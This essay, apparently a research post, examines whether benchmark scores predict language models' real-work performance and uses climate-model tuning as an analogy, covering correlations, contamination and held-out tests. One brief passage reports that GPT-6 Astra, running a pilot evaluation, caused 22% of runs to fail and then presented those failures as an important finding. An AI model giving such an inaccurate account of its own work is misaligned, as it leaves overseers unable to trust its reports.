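The closest 2026 equivalent to these tests is Zhu's *One Capability or Many?*, which analyzes a snapshot of the Artificial Analysis leaderboard from 6 July 2026. An advantage of this leaderboard is that one organization tests every model in the same way. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with scores on all twelve benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so some models appear more than once. Every pair of benchmarks was positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79.

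Other collections of models and benchmarks give similar results, including one by Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*:

| | Models | Tests | Share of variation in the first component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Nearly 80% |
| Kearns | 4,395 | 18 at a time | At least 73% |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

For comparison, Krakauer gives a typical figure of 40 to 60% for people taking a range of mental tests. The figure for language models is higher partly because newer models tend to be better at everything. In Zhu's data, release date accounts for about half of the variation in the main factor. Adjusting for release date lowers that factor's share of the benchmarks' common variation from 74.5% to 59.6%, so a strong common factor remains among models of the same age.

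Four of Zhu's twelve benchmarks, including a set of professional tasks called GDPval, are meant to resemble paid work, but they did not form a factor of their own. When Zhu hid one of them and predicted it from the other eleven, using three factors instead of one slightly reduced the squared error, by 0.037 on a scale where always guessing the average would give an error of about 1. With another family of statistical methods, one factor did better. A single overall score therefore captures most of what the benchmarks have in common. But Zhu was filling in missing scores for models from one snapshot, which is easier than forecasting the scores of a later, stronger model.

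*The Price of Intelligence* (2026) places models on a single capability scale and compares it with other rankings. The scale has a correlation of 0.93 with Epoch AI's index across 504 models, which isn't surprising because both combine benchmark scores. The comparison with LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena) is more useful because LMArena ranks models by people's votes. That correlation has a magnitude of 0.70 across 69 models.

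Agreement between benchmarks is weaker evidence than it seems, because developers who prepare heavily for one popular benchmark probably prepare for others too. In the invented ensemble from earlier, two benchmarks that share only θ have a correlation of 0.80 with each other and with the outcome. If preparation also raises both of a developer's scores by the same amount, and that amount varies between developers with a variance of 0.5, the correlation between the benchmarks rises to 0.86. Someone who looked only at the benchmarks would think the forecast had improved, but each benchmark's correlation with the outcome falls to 0.68.

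New tests are more informative because developers have had no time to prepare for them. *FrontierMat* (2026), a benchmark of research problems in materials science, gives some evidence that high scores on older benchmarks carry over to new ones. Among five general-purpose models, the two GPT-6 models ranked above the other three in 94% of 10,000 random resamplings of the problems. One of them, GPT-6 Astra, was also at or near the top of Epoch AI's index.

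### Comparing only the best models

Two benchmarks can correlate strongly across hundreds of models and still rank the best models differently. Suppose their correlation is 0.79, Zhu's average, and only the top tenth of models on one benchmark are kept. If scores follow a bell curve, the narrower range of scores alone lowers the correlation to about 0.47. With ten models left, a correlation of that size would not be distinguishable from zero.

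This makes Krakauer's most striking result hard to interpret. Krakauer grouped models by release date and used the same four benchmarks for each group (MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval). The first component's share was 92% for models released between March 2023 and March 2024, 80% for the next six months and 64% after that. The average correlation fell from 0.90 to 0.73 and then to 0.43. Krakauer suggests that reasoning models have become more specialized, so mathematical ability is now less closely correlated with general knowledge.

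But the last period has only four models. With four models and four benchmarks, random scores would give a first component of about 60% on average, so 64% is no evidence either way about how many abilities there are. Krakauer also warns that the sample is too small for a statistical conclusion. Scores on these benchmarks were also close to the maximum by then, which leaves little variation for measuring a correlation. Zhu's figure of 79% comes from newer models, harder benchmarks and a much larger sample, though that sample includes many weaker models as well as the leaders.

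Comparisons of only a few models can show strong or weak agreement by chance. *Language Equality has a Price* (2026) tested models in extended conversations across European languages. Its ranking of five models agreed with LMArena's on eight of the ten possible pairs, but on only five with the ranking from BrowseComp, a test of finding information online. Even the agreement with LMArena isn't strong evidence of a relationship, because two unrelated rankings of five models agree on at least eight pairs about 12% of the time. The researchers call these comparisons descriptive.

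Even without sampling error, two models can have almost the same score near a benchmark's maximum and still differ widely on another test. Two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older materials science test, but were 18.7 points apart on FrontierMat. According to Zhu, a 2026 study by Akhtar and colleagues found that scores were near the maximum on nearly half of 60 benchmarks, and that this was more likely for older benchmarks.

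More tests can make up for this. *The Price of Intelligence* reports that its scale was most precise for the best models, where the researchers had expected it to be least precise. This happened because developers and leaderboards test leading models on more benchmarks. A combined index therefore predicts better for the best models than any one old benchmark, provided that enough of the benchmarks in it are still difficult.

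### Benchmark scores and real work

Epoch AI has compared its own index with how well models do its staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks such as designing graphics, analysing data and planning research projects. People graded the results by the standards they would apply to an employee, and a score of 100% meant that Epoch could safely hand the task over. This first round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

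The leaders, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, both averaged 65% on real work. They also nearly tied on the index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, gives scores of 166 for GPT-6 Astra and 164 for Fable 5.1.

The next round, in November, had a different result. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that these two successors roughly tied at the top of the index, but GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% on the hand-graded tasks, 17 points below Fable 5.2. None of the six models tested met the employee standard on any task.

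One pair of models with the same index score can't show that the index no longer predicts real work. A correlation describes how the outcome changes with the predictor, and here the predictor is the same for both models. The gap between their performance on real work measures only the scatter around the trend line.

That scatter can be large even when the correlation is strong. Suppose scores on real work have a standard deviation of 15 points across models and a correlation of 0.8 with the index. Two models with the same index score would then differ by at least 17 points about 18% of the time, compared with about 42% if there were no correlation. The stronger correlation makes small gaps more likely and large ones less likely, but a gap of almost exactly 17 points is about equally likely either way, so Hong's pair is almost no evidence for a correlation of 0.8 over none, or the reverse.

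Adding the October pair, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, changes the result. Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in another issue of *The Epoch Brief*), ten points above Lee's figure for Fable 5.1, and its work improved too. GPT-6.2 Astra gained on the index without improving on the work. If the two rounds are comparable, the correlation across all four models is about 0.6. That certainly isn't a collapse in the correlation, but four models are far too few to trust the number.

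The order reverses on another set of professional tasks. In *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx*, Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) used 206 tasks in fields including finance, law, chip design and biology. GPT-6.2 Astra came first, although it did badly at software engineering. "Real work" covers many outcomes, so a benchmark can forecast some kinds better than others. Zhu mentions a study of only ten models by Wan and colleagues, in which benchmarks designed around particular occupations usually predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did.

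### Good scores and acceptable work

A system can also score high but rarely produce usable work. Hong and colleagues point out that a score of 65% was still a failure on every task, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* applies this pass-or-fail standard to freelance projects in areas such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges decide whether a paying client would accept the AI's work as at least equal to a professional's.

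The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects when the test came out. Later, GPT-5.5 succeeded on 6.3%, Opus 4.8 on 8.3% and Fable 5 on 15.8%. Some of that increase may come from the better supporting software that the Center introduced along with the newer models.

Benchmark scores may still be related to success on real work despite these low rates. If a project has 20 parts that must all be right, a model that gets each part right 90% of the time completes 12% of such projects, one at 95% completes 36%, and one at 99% completes 82%. The success rate rises with the benchmark score, but a score of 90% doesn't mean the model is nearly able to do the job. A forecaster who has some results from real projects can fit an S-shaped curve to this sort of relationship.

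Programming has the same problem. In METR's experiments, maintainers would have rejected many of the high-scoring models' code changes. Automated tests check whether software behaves correctly in certain cases, while a maintainer may also care whether the code is clear, fits the project and will be easy to change later. A model could therefore pass the tests without cheating and still write code that maintainers would reject.

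The choice of tasks affects the comparison too. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from its evaluation because Fable 5.1 could usually do it in one attempt. This is reasonable for a test of what remains to automate, but it removes a success from the average. If an evaluator keeps dropping tasks that models have mastered, scores on "real work" can stay flat while models take over more of it.

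### Why did the forecast fail?

The two Qwen models are the easiest case to explain, because their MaScQA scores were so close to the maximum that the test could barely separate them. One model may also have been optimized more for the test, but the near-maximum scores are enough to explain the failure.

A difference in abilities is a more plausible explanation for Epoch's tied pair than a ceiling, because the index still separates new models from old ones. Models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that needed judgement. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too little room to answer, so 22% of runs produced nothing. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models. Few benchmarks test whether a model notices this kind of mistake.

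An overall index can also hide differences in what models are good at. In Lee's breakdown, Fable 5.1 leads GPT-6 Astra on software engineering, 167 to 164, even though Fable was slightly behind overall. A forecaster could correct for this by giving the relevant benchmarks more weight, as Ruan and colleagues' method does when it fits a target.

Optimization probably also contributes. Hong and colleagues compare it to teaching a student to the SAT, and list it among the reasons that benchmark scores overstate practical usefulness. But they didn't measure how much each developer had optimized for the benchmarks. Without that measurement, or a matched set of new questions, we can't conclude from the 17-point gap that OpenAI did so more than Anthropic.

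Forecasts of a model's abilities can fail even when they don't rely on a benchmark score that developers could optimize. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed attempts to forecast larger models' task performance from how well smaller ones predict text. The results followed a straight-line trend, after a suitable transformation, in only 39% of cases, and apparently minor changes to the experiment could alter the trend completely. Some of the failures of benchmark scores to forecast other abilities would therefore have happened even if no developer had trained for a test.

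## When can an optimized predictor still be trusted?

A predictor that developers have optimized can still support a forecast if the outcome changed along with it, or if some models or test questions were unaffected by the optimization. A correlation alone rarely shows whether either condition holds. Philosophers and climate scientists also disagree on the more basic question of whether a match that developers aimed for counts as evidence at all.

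### Using the same observation twice

The IPCC took a strict view in its Fifth Assessment Report, writing that "the quantities that are tuned cannot be used in model evaluation" and that closely related quantities provide only weak tests (quoted in Steele and Werndl, 2016, *The Diversity of Model Tuning Practices in Climate Science*).

The philosophers Steele and Werndl (2013), in *Climate Models, Calibration, and Confirmation*, had already argued against such a rule. They treat a climate model as a family of versions that differ in their uncertain settings. Tuning compares the versions with an observation and favours those that fit, which is an ordinary test of hypotheses against evidence. The same comparison can favour one family over another, because probability theory gives

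probability of the observation under a family = sum over its versions of (probability under that version × prior plausibility of that version)

Suppose models P and Q each have four equally plausible versions. The observed warming has a probability of 0.4, 0.3, 0.1 and 0 under P's versions, and 0.4, 0, 0 and 0 under Q's. Each group releases the version that best matches the observation, and the two releases match it equally well. But the average probability across all four versions is 0.2 for P and 0.1 for Q, so the observation favours P by two to one. The same observation has been used to tune both models and to choose between them, without being counted twice.

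A family also gains support if the versions that fit are the more plausible ones. If Q could match past warming only with an amount of particle cooling that most scientists consider unlikely, the match would support Q less.

Steele and Werndl find real examples of this reasoning in climate science. In 2002, Harvey and Kaufmann compared simple climate models driven by human influences alone with models that also included natural influences. They used past temperatures to estimate both climate sensitivity and aerosol forcing. All the best-fitting models included natural influences, and their aerosol forcing lay between 0 and −1.5 watts per square metre. The same temperatures thus provided both an estimate of the forcing and evidence for the models with natural influences over those without.

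The argument depends on knowing how the rejected versions performed. When a modelling group publishes only its best version, outsiders can't see the difference between P and Q.

People can also count the same evidence twice by mistake. A detective who suspects a rich visitor because of an earring at the crime scene can't then cite the earring as further proof. In the example, someone who already prefers P by two to one because of past warming will get four to one if they apply the warming again. Steele and Werndl accept this danger with climate models, because scientists have presumably already rejected many designs that didn't fit the record.

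They accept two other limits. Past data may be irrelevant to a future in which different processes matter, and in that case holding some of it back for testing wouldn't help. The comparison also ranks only the models under consideration, so P can beat Q even if both leave out a process that will matter in 2100.

Steele and Werndl (2016) extend the argument to methods that don't use prior plausibility. For example, Stone and colleagues (2007) used temperatures from 1940 to 2005 to estimate how strongly the climate had responded to greenhouse gases, sulphate particles, volcanic eruptions and changes in sunlight. They then used the same temperatures to determine that a model needed to include the first three influences but not changes in sunlight.

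Cross-validation falls between the two positions. Each round tests a model on data not used to fit it, so unused data have a special role. But over all the rounds, every data point is used for both fitting and testing. Steele and Werndl, in *Model-Selection Theory*, conclude that the usual intuitions about unused data are too crude.

Frisch (2014), in *A Philosopher's Look at Model-Tuning*, defends a weaker version of the scientists' rule. Under certain conditions, which Frisch thinks climate modelling meets, a success is stronger evidence for a model if developers didn't tune the model to achieve it. Some of a model's good features are hard to detect directly, and an untuned success can reveal them.

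A match with observations can be much weaker evidence of sound physics if developers tuned the model to produce it. As a hypothetical example, suppose that without tuning, a model with sound physics matches some observation 80% of the time and a model with poor physics 20% of the time. An untuned match then favours sound physics by four to one. If developers tune the models to match it, sound models might succeed 95% of the time and poor ones 90%, so a match would favour sound physics by only 1.06 to one.

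Steele and Werndl's method would give the same two ratios, and Frisch also argues in terms of probabilities, so they disagree less about logic than about which situation is typical. Steele and Werndl grant that scientists are right to distrust ad hoc adjustments, which improve a model's fit but make its physics less plausible, but they object to extending that distrust to all tuning. For large climate models, Frisch's description seems closer to the truth, because outsiders rarely see the versions that developers rejected.

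### When the ensemble already reflects the observation

Nijsse notes that an emergent constraint resembles the confirmation of a model but differs from it mathematically. In confirmation, a model gains or loses support according to how well it fits observations, whereas a model that fits badly still helps determine the line in an emergent constraint. The observation is used only at the end, to read off the forecast. Nijsse also notes that, as of 2020, nobody knew how much tuning affected the conclusions.

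The effect of earlier tuning therefore depends on what it did to the line. In the invented ensemble of θ and φ, the original forecast was 0.8 ± 0.67. If a researcher has already discarded the models far from the observation, the line hasn't moved. Reading it at the observed value still gives 0.8 ± 0.67, so using the observation for both steps doesn't double count it.

Taking the surviving models' outcomes, 0.8 ± 0.69, as a starting estimate and then applying the observation as if it were new would count the observation twice. The result would be 0.98 ± 0.53, which is too high, and its error range is too narrow. If the groups had adjusted φ, a refitted line would be flat, so the observation wouldn't change the forecast.

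### Five checks on one ensemble

An invented example shows how a forecaster might tell these cases apart. Forty climate models simulate the percentage of a stretch of ocean covered by low cloud. Across the models, climate sensitivity rises by 0.112 °C for each percentage point of cloud cover, with a scatter of 0.57 °C around this line. Satellites measure the real cover as 34%, give or take 1 point, so the forecast sensitivity is 3.65 ± 0.58 °C.

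The same groups then release a new generation of models, half of them tuned to the satellite figure:

| | Earlier models (40) | New, not tuned to cover (20) | New, tuned to cover (20) | All new models (40) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average cover (%) | 30 | 30 | 34 | 32 |
| Spread of cover (points) | 5.0 | 5.0 | 1.2 | 4.1 |
| Average sensitivity (°C) | 3.20 | 3.20 | 3.25 | 3.23 |
| Spread of sensitivity (°C) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.79 |
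| Correlation | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0 | 0.44 |
| Forecast at 34% cover (°C) | 3.65 | 3.65 | 3.25 | 3.39 |

Someone who saw only the last column would find a weaker correlation and a lower forecast, and might put both down to better physics.

**A forecaster needs to know what developers optimized.** The middle columns exist only because the groups said what they had tuned to. Without that information, a forecaster could guess that the models clustered near 34% had been tuned, but some would be there by chance. Asking about related targets also helps, since a group that tuned reflected sunlight may have changed cloud cover in the process. For a language model, the forecaster needs to know which benchmarks the developer trained for and whether it used scores to choose between versions.

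**Compare the predictor's remaining spread with its measurement error.** If models have a spread d and the measurement has an error s, the uncertainty about where the Earth lies among the models falls from d to

d × s ÷ √(d² + s²)

This is a fall of 80% among the untuned models, from 5 points to 0.98, but only 36% among the tuned ones, from 1.2 to 0.77. The satellite figure can therefore barely distinguish between the tuned models. Nearly all of the combined spread of 4.1 points comes from the untuned half, so its size is misleading.

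RealClimate's argument about the range of past warming in CMIP5 was a check of this kind, but as the example shows, some groups can have tuned closely even when the range is wide. Benchmark scores have measurement error too. If a model solves 80% of 500 tasks, its score has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so a lead of a point or two over another model is only weak evidence that it is better.

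**One check is to compare outcomes before and after tuning.** Suppose the earlier versions of the 20 tuned models had the same averages as the full set. Their cover has then risen by 4 points on average, and the old line predicts that sensitivity should rise by 0.45 °C. It actually rose by 0.05 °C. If the individual changes have a standard deviation of 0.3 °C, the average change is uncertain by only 0.07 °C, so chance can't explain the shortfall. The spread of sensitivities should also have fallen to about 0.59 °C if the models had moved along the line to 34% cover, but it has hardly changed, so the groups have mostly adjusted φ.

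This is the most powerful of the five checks in the example because it compares each model with its own predecessor. But groups change many things between generations. A new formula for ice clouds could raise sensitivity and make the tuning look successful, or lower it and hide a real improvement. Ideally, the comparison would use versions from just before and just after the tuning, but groups seldom publish these. With benchmarks, a forecaster should compare the average outcome as well as its spread, to catch a boost that is equal across models.

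One check is to refit the line separately for tuned and untuned models. The tuned models have a slope of zero, but their cover varies so little that the slope is uncertain by 0.15 °C per point and could easily be 0.112, as before. The height of the two lines is more informative. At 34% cover, the untuned models' line gives 3.65 °C and the tuned models average 3.25 °C. The difference of 0.40 °C has an uncertainty of 0.24 °C, so it is only suggestive.

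Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did something similar when they estimated a separate lead for language models trained after November 2023. In both fields, splitting the models leaves fewer in each group, and the groups may differ in other ways. For example, developers who tune carefully may also write better formulas.

**One check is to test the line on models or questions that nobody used to find it.** If ten more untuned models became available, the untuned line would predict their sensitivity with a typical error of about 0.6 °C, compared with 0.8 °C for guessing the average every time. For the 20 tuned models, the line's typical error is 0.89 °C, which is worse than guessing. So the relationship is real, but it no longer holds for models tuned to it.

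A climate scientist can still use the untuned models, and should keep the forecast of about 3.65 °C, with an uncertainty of 0.6 °C. If the same numbers described language models, and the next model came from a developer that optimizes for the benchmark, the best forecast would be the tuned models' average, 3.25, regardless of the new model's benchmark score.

### Passing or failing a test on new models

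Real constraints on climate sensitivity have had mixed results on the last check. Schlund and colleagues tested seven of them on CMIP6. Williamson and colleagues report that three still had statistically significant skill, two no longer had any, and two, including the one by Cox and colleagues, were unclear.

One of the three surviving constraints, published by Volodin in 2008, is based on the difference in cloud cover between the tropics and the southern mid-latitudes. It also held in CMIP3 and CMIP5, but nobody has given a plausible physical explanation for it. Modelling groups reuse code from one generation to the next, so a constraint that rests on a coincidence or a shared error can still hold in newer models.

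A sound constraint can also fail the test, and Nijsse lists a few ways this can happen. Modeling groups may have corrected the process behind the constraint, so that their models no longer differ in it. Or the constraint may depend on a process that older models left out, so it can't appear in them. After a failed test, researchers should therefore return to the comparison of outcomes. If the models' forecasts have also converged, the constraint may have helped narrow their range.

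### Keeping some observations out of tuning

Climate modellers could make these checks easier by agreeing not to tune to certain data. Nowack and Watson-Parris (2025), in *Why all emergent constraints are wrong but some are useful*, compare tuning to training a machine learning model. Such a model can overfit, meaning that it fits its training data very well but fails on new data, so researchers test it on data it hasn't seen. Nowack and Watson-Parris suggest that climate models need the same treatment. For example, all groups might tune only to data up to 2005, which would leave about two decades for testing.

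They acknowledge that the comparison isn't exact. A climate model has to obey physical laws, which limits how much tuning can adjust it to fit the data.

One drawback of the proposal is that developers would give up the most recent satellite measurements as a guide. It would also be hard to enforce. Developers know roughly how much the Earth has warmed since 2005, and that knowledge could influence which version they keep even if no one tunes to it. Two decades is also a short time. A model could fail because the real ocean was in an unusual phase, or pass because it had the right amount of warming in the wrong places.

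Nowack and Watson-Parris prefer a different kind of predictor, called controlling-factor analysis, which Nowack helped develop with Ceppi in a 2021 study of clouds. The method starts with the month-to-month variations in each climate model's simulation of the past. For every place on the map, it fits a statistical formula for how the energy effect of the clouds there depends on conditions across a wide surrounding area, chiefly surface temperature and the stability of the lower atmosphere.

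The researchers then give the formula the temperature and stability changes from the same model's run with four times as much carbon dioxide, and check whether it predicts that model's cloud changes. Across 52 models, the predicted and simulated cloud feedbacks had a correlation of 0.87. Finally, they estimate the real feedback by replacing each model's formula with ones learned from observations.

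Ordinary tuning is less likely to spoil this predictor than to spoil a single average, because a modeling group that matches today's cloud cover hasn't necessarily matched the way clouds respond to a warm month. Researchers can also test the formula on a strongly warmed climate, but only a simulated one, so the test won't reveal a process that every model lacks. The method also takes the future pattern of temperatures from the models, so it doesn't reduce the large uncertainty in that pattern.

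### Records and deliberate changes

Publishing tuning records takes much less work. Science of Doom's *Models on and off the catwalk part six tuning and seasonal contrasts* (2017), which discusses the review by Hourdin and colleagues, stresses that modellers need to specify their target. A list of targets is enough to divide an ensemble into tuned and untuned models. To separate θ from φ, a group would also have to report which settings it changed and how the changes affected the model's sensitivity, which requires extra runs. Even a full record won't include a setting that a developer left unchanged because the warming already looked right.

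A perturbed-parameter ensemble can supply some of what the record lacks. Williamson and colleagues describe two ways to use one. Researchers can change a setting that should be unrelated to a constraint and check that the model's forecast stays the same. Or they can take a setting that should drive the constraint, push it to the edge of its plausible range, and see whether the model moves towards the edge of the fitted relationship.

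In the cloud example, a group could vary each setting that changes cloud cover and record how sensitivity responds. It would then know, before tuning, which adjustments were likely to improve the forecast. But groups rarely have enough computing time for this, because the standard CMIP runs use most of it. The results would also apply only to that model's equations, and relationships found in one model often don't hold in others.

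### Keeping every acceptable version

Most groups tune a model until they have one good version and publish that. History matching instead discards the bad versions and keeps all the rest.

Researchers first choose the uncertain settings, perhaps 20 of them, and a plausible range for each. They run the model with a varied sample of settings, fit an emulator to the results, and use it to give each possible version a score:

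implausibility = |observed value − predicted value| ÷ √(measurement variance + emulator variance + variance allowed for the model's own flaws)

Researchers rule out versions of the model that score above a cutoff, commonly 3. They then run the model again with settings from the remaining region, fit a better emulator there, and repeat the process.

Suppose the observed cloud cover is 34%, the measurement error is 1 point, the emulator's error is 1.5 points, and the researchers allow 2 points for the model's flaws. The denominator is then 2.7. The researchers discard a version with a predicted cover of 24%, which scores 3.7, and keep one with 27%, which scores 2.6. In the next round, the emulator's error falls to 0.3 points, which raises the second version's score to 3.1, so they discard it too.

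Nijsse compares history matching with full Bayesian calibration, which assigns a probability to every combination of settings. History matching gives no probabilities but takes less computation, because the emulator doesn't have to work well for settings that produce an absurd climate.

Researchers can make the before-and-after comparison within a single model by checking how far the sensitivities of the surviving versions still differ. Peatier and colleagues cite their own work and a 2023 study by Hourdin and colleagues as evidence that one model can have several calibrations that produce very different future climates.

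They also explain why few groups work this way. The necessary ensembles take a lot of computing, and developers still have to advise on where to start looking. Since no version matches detailed maps of many variables, the researchers also have to choose an error tolerance that is loose enough to keep some versions but strict enough to teach them something. The choice of data also matters. Peatier and colleagues mention a 2022 study by Howland and colleagues in which seasonal averages narrowed the uncertainty of a model's predictions more than annual averages did.

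History matching can't repair a model whose equations are wrong. It explores one model thoroughly but, as Nijsse points out, loses the information that comes from comparing models with different equations.

### Private and new questions

For language models, the closest equivalent of an observation not used for tuning is a question that no developer has seen. A benchmark's creators can keep some questions private or write new ones after the models come out.

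Private test questions prevent simple memorization as long as they stay private. But a developer that runs its model on its own computers receives the questions whenever somebody tests it. Even without reading the questions, a developer that can submit many versions of its model and see the scores can pick one that scored well by chance. Secrecy also makes faulty questions harder to find. OpenAI could audit SWE-bench Verified, and others could check SWE-Bench Pro, because the tasks were public.

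New questions avoid the problem of leaks for a while, but they take more work, because people have to write them and then show, as Zhang and colleagues did, that they are no harder than the old ones. If they are harder, every model's score on the old questions seems inflated. A forecaster can still compare how far each model's score drops. If the new questions are 3 points harder for every model, one that drops by 3 points has probably not memorized the old questions, while one that drops by 12 probably has memorized some of them.

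Neither method detects training on the type of question. A model trained on 100,000 multiple-choice questions will also do well on a private multiple-choice test. To detect such training, testers have to change the question format, as Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did with MMLU.

Developers could also disclose what they trained for, which would allow the first of the five checks and require them to give up almost nothing except commercial secrecy. However, a forecaster who knows that a model practised on mathematical problems still doesn't know how many points to subtract. Outsiders can't easily verify a disclosure, and developers can't disclose contamination they don't know about.

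### Giving every model the same preparation

Testers can train every model for a benchmark instead of trying to find out which ones have already been trained for it. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues did this for two benchmarks. *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings* (Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt, 2025) applied the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks, training each model on practice material for a benchmark before testing it there.

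Without this step, benchmarks often ranked the models differently, even when they were supposed to measure similar skills, but after it the rankings agreed much more closely. Equal preparation should have this effect if developers had previously prepared for some benchmarks and not others. Suppose two benchmarks share a θ with variance 1, and each has its own φ, also with variance 1, so that their correlation is 0.5. If common training cuts the variance of each φ to 0.25, the correlation rises to 0.8.

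Agreement between benchmarks is weak evidence on its own, but the common training also restored a relationship between the models' benchmark results and how well they predict ordinary text, which is measured separately from the benchmarks.

The method takes 1,464 separate training runs to cover every model and benchmark in the study, and it requires a kind of access that many commercial developers don't offer. It also does little about contamination, because a model that has memorized the test questions can still reproduce the answers after every model has been trained for the benchmark.

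Testing a model after extra training indicates how good it could become at a task. A company that plans to train a model on its own documents may want to know this. Someone who will use the model as released needs to know how it performs without the extra training, and a fresh set of questions is a better guide to that.
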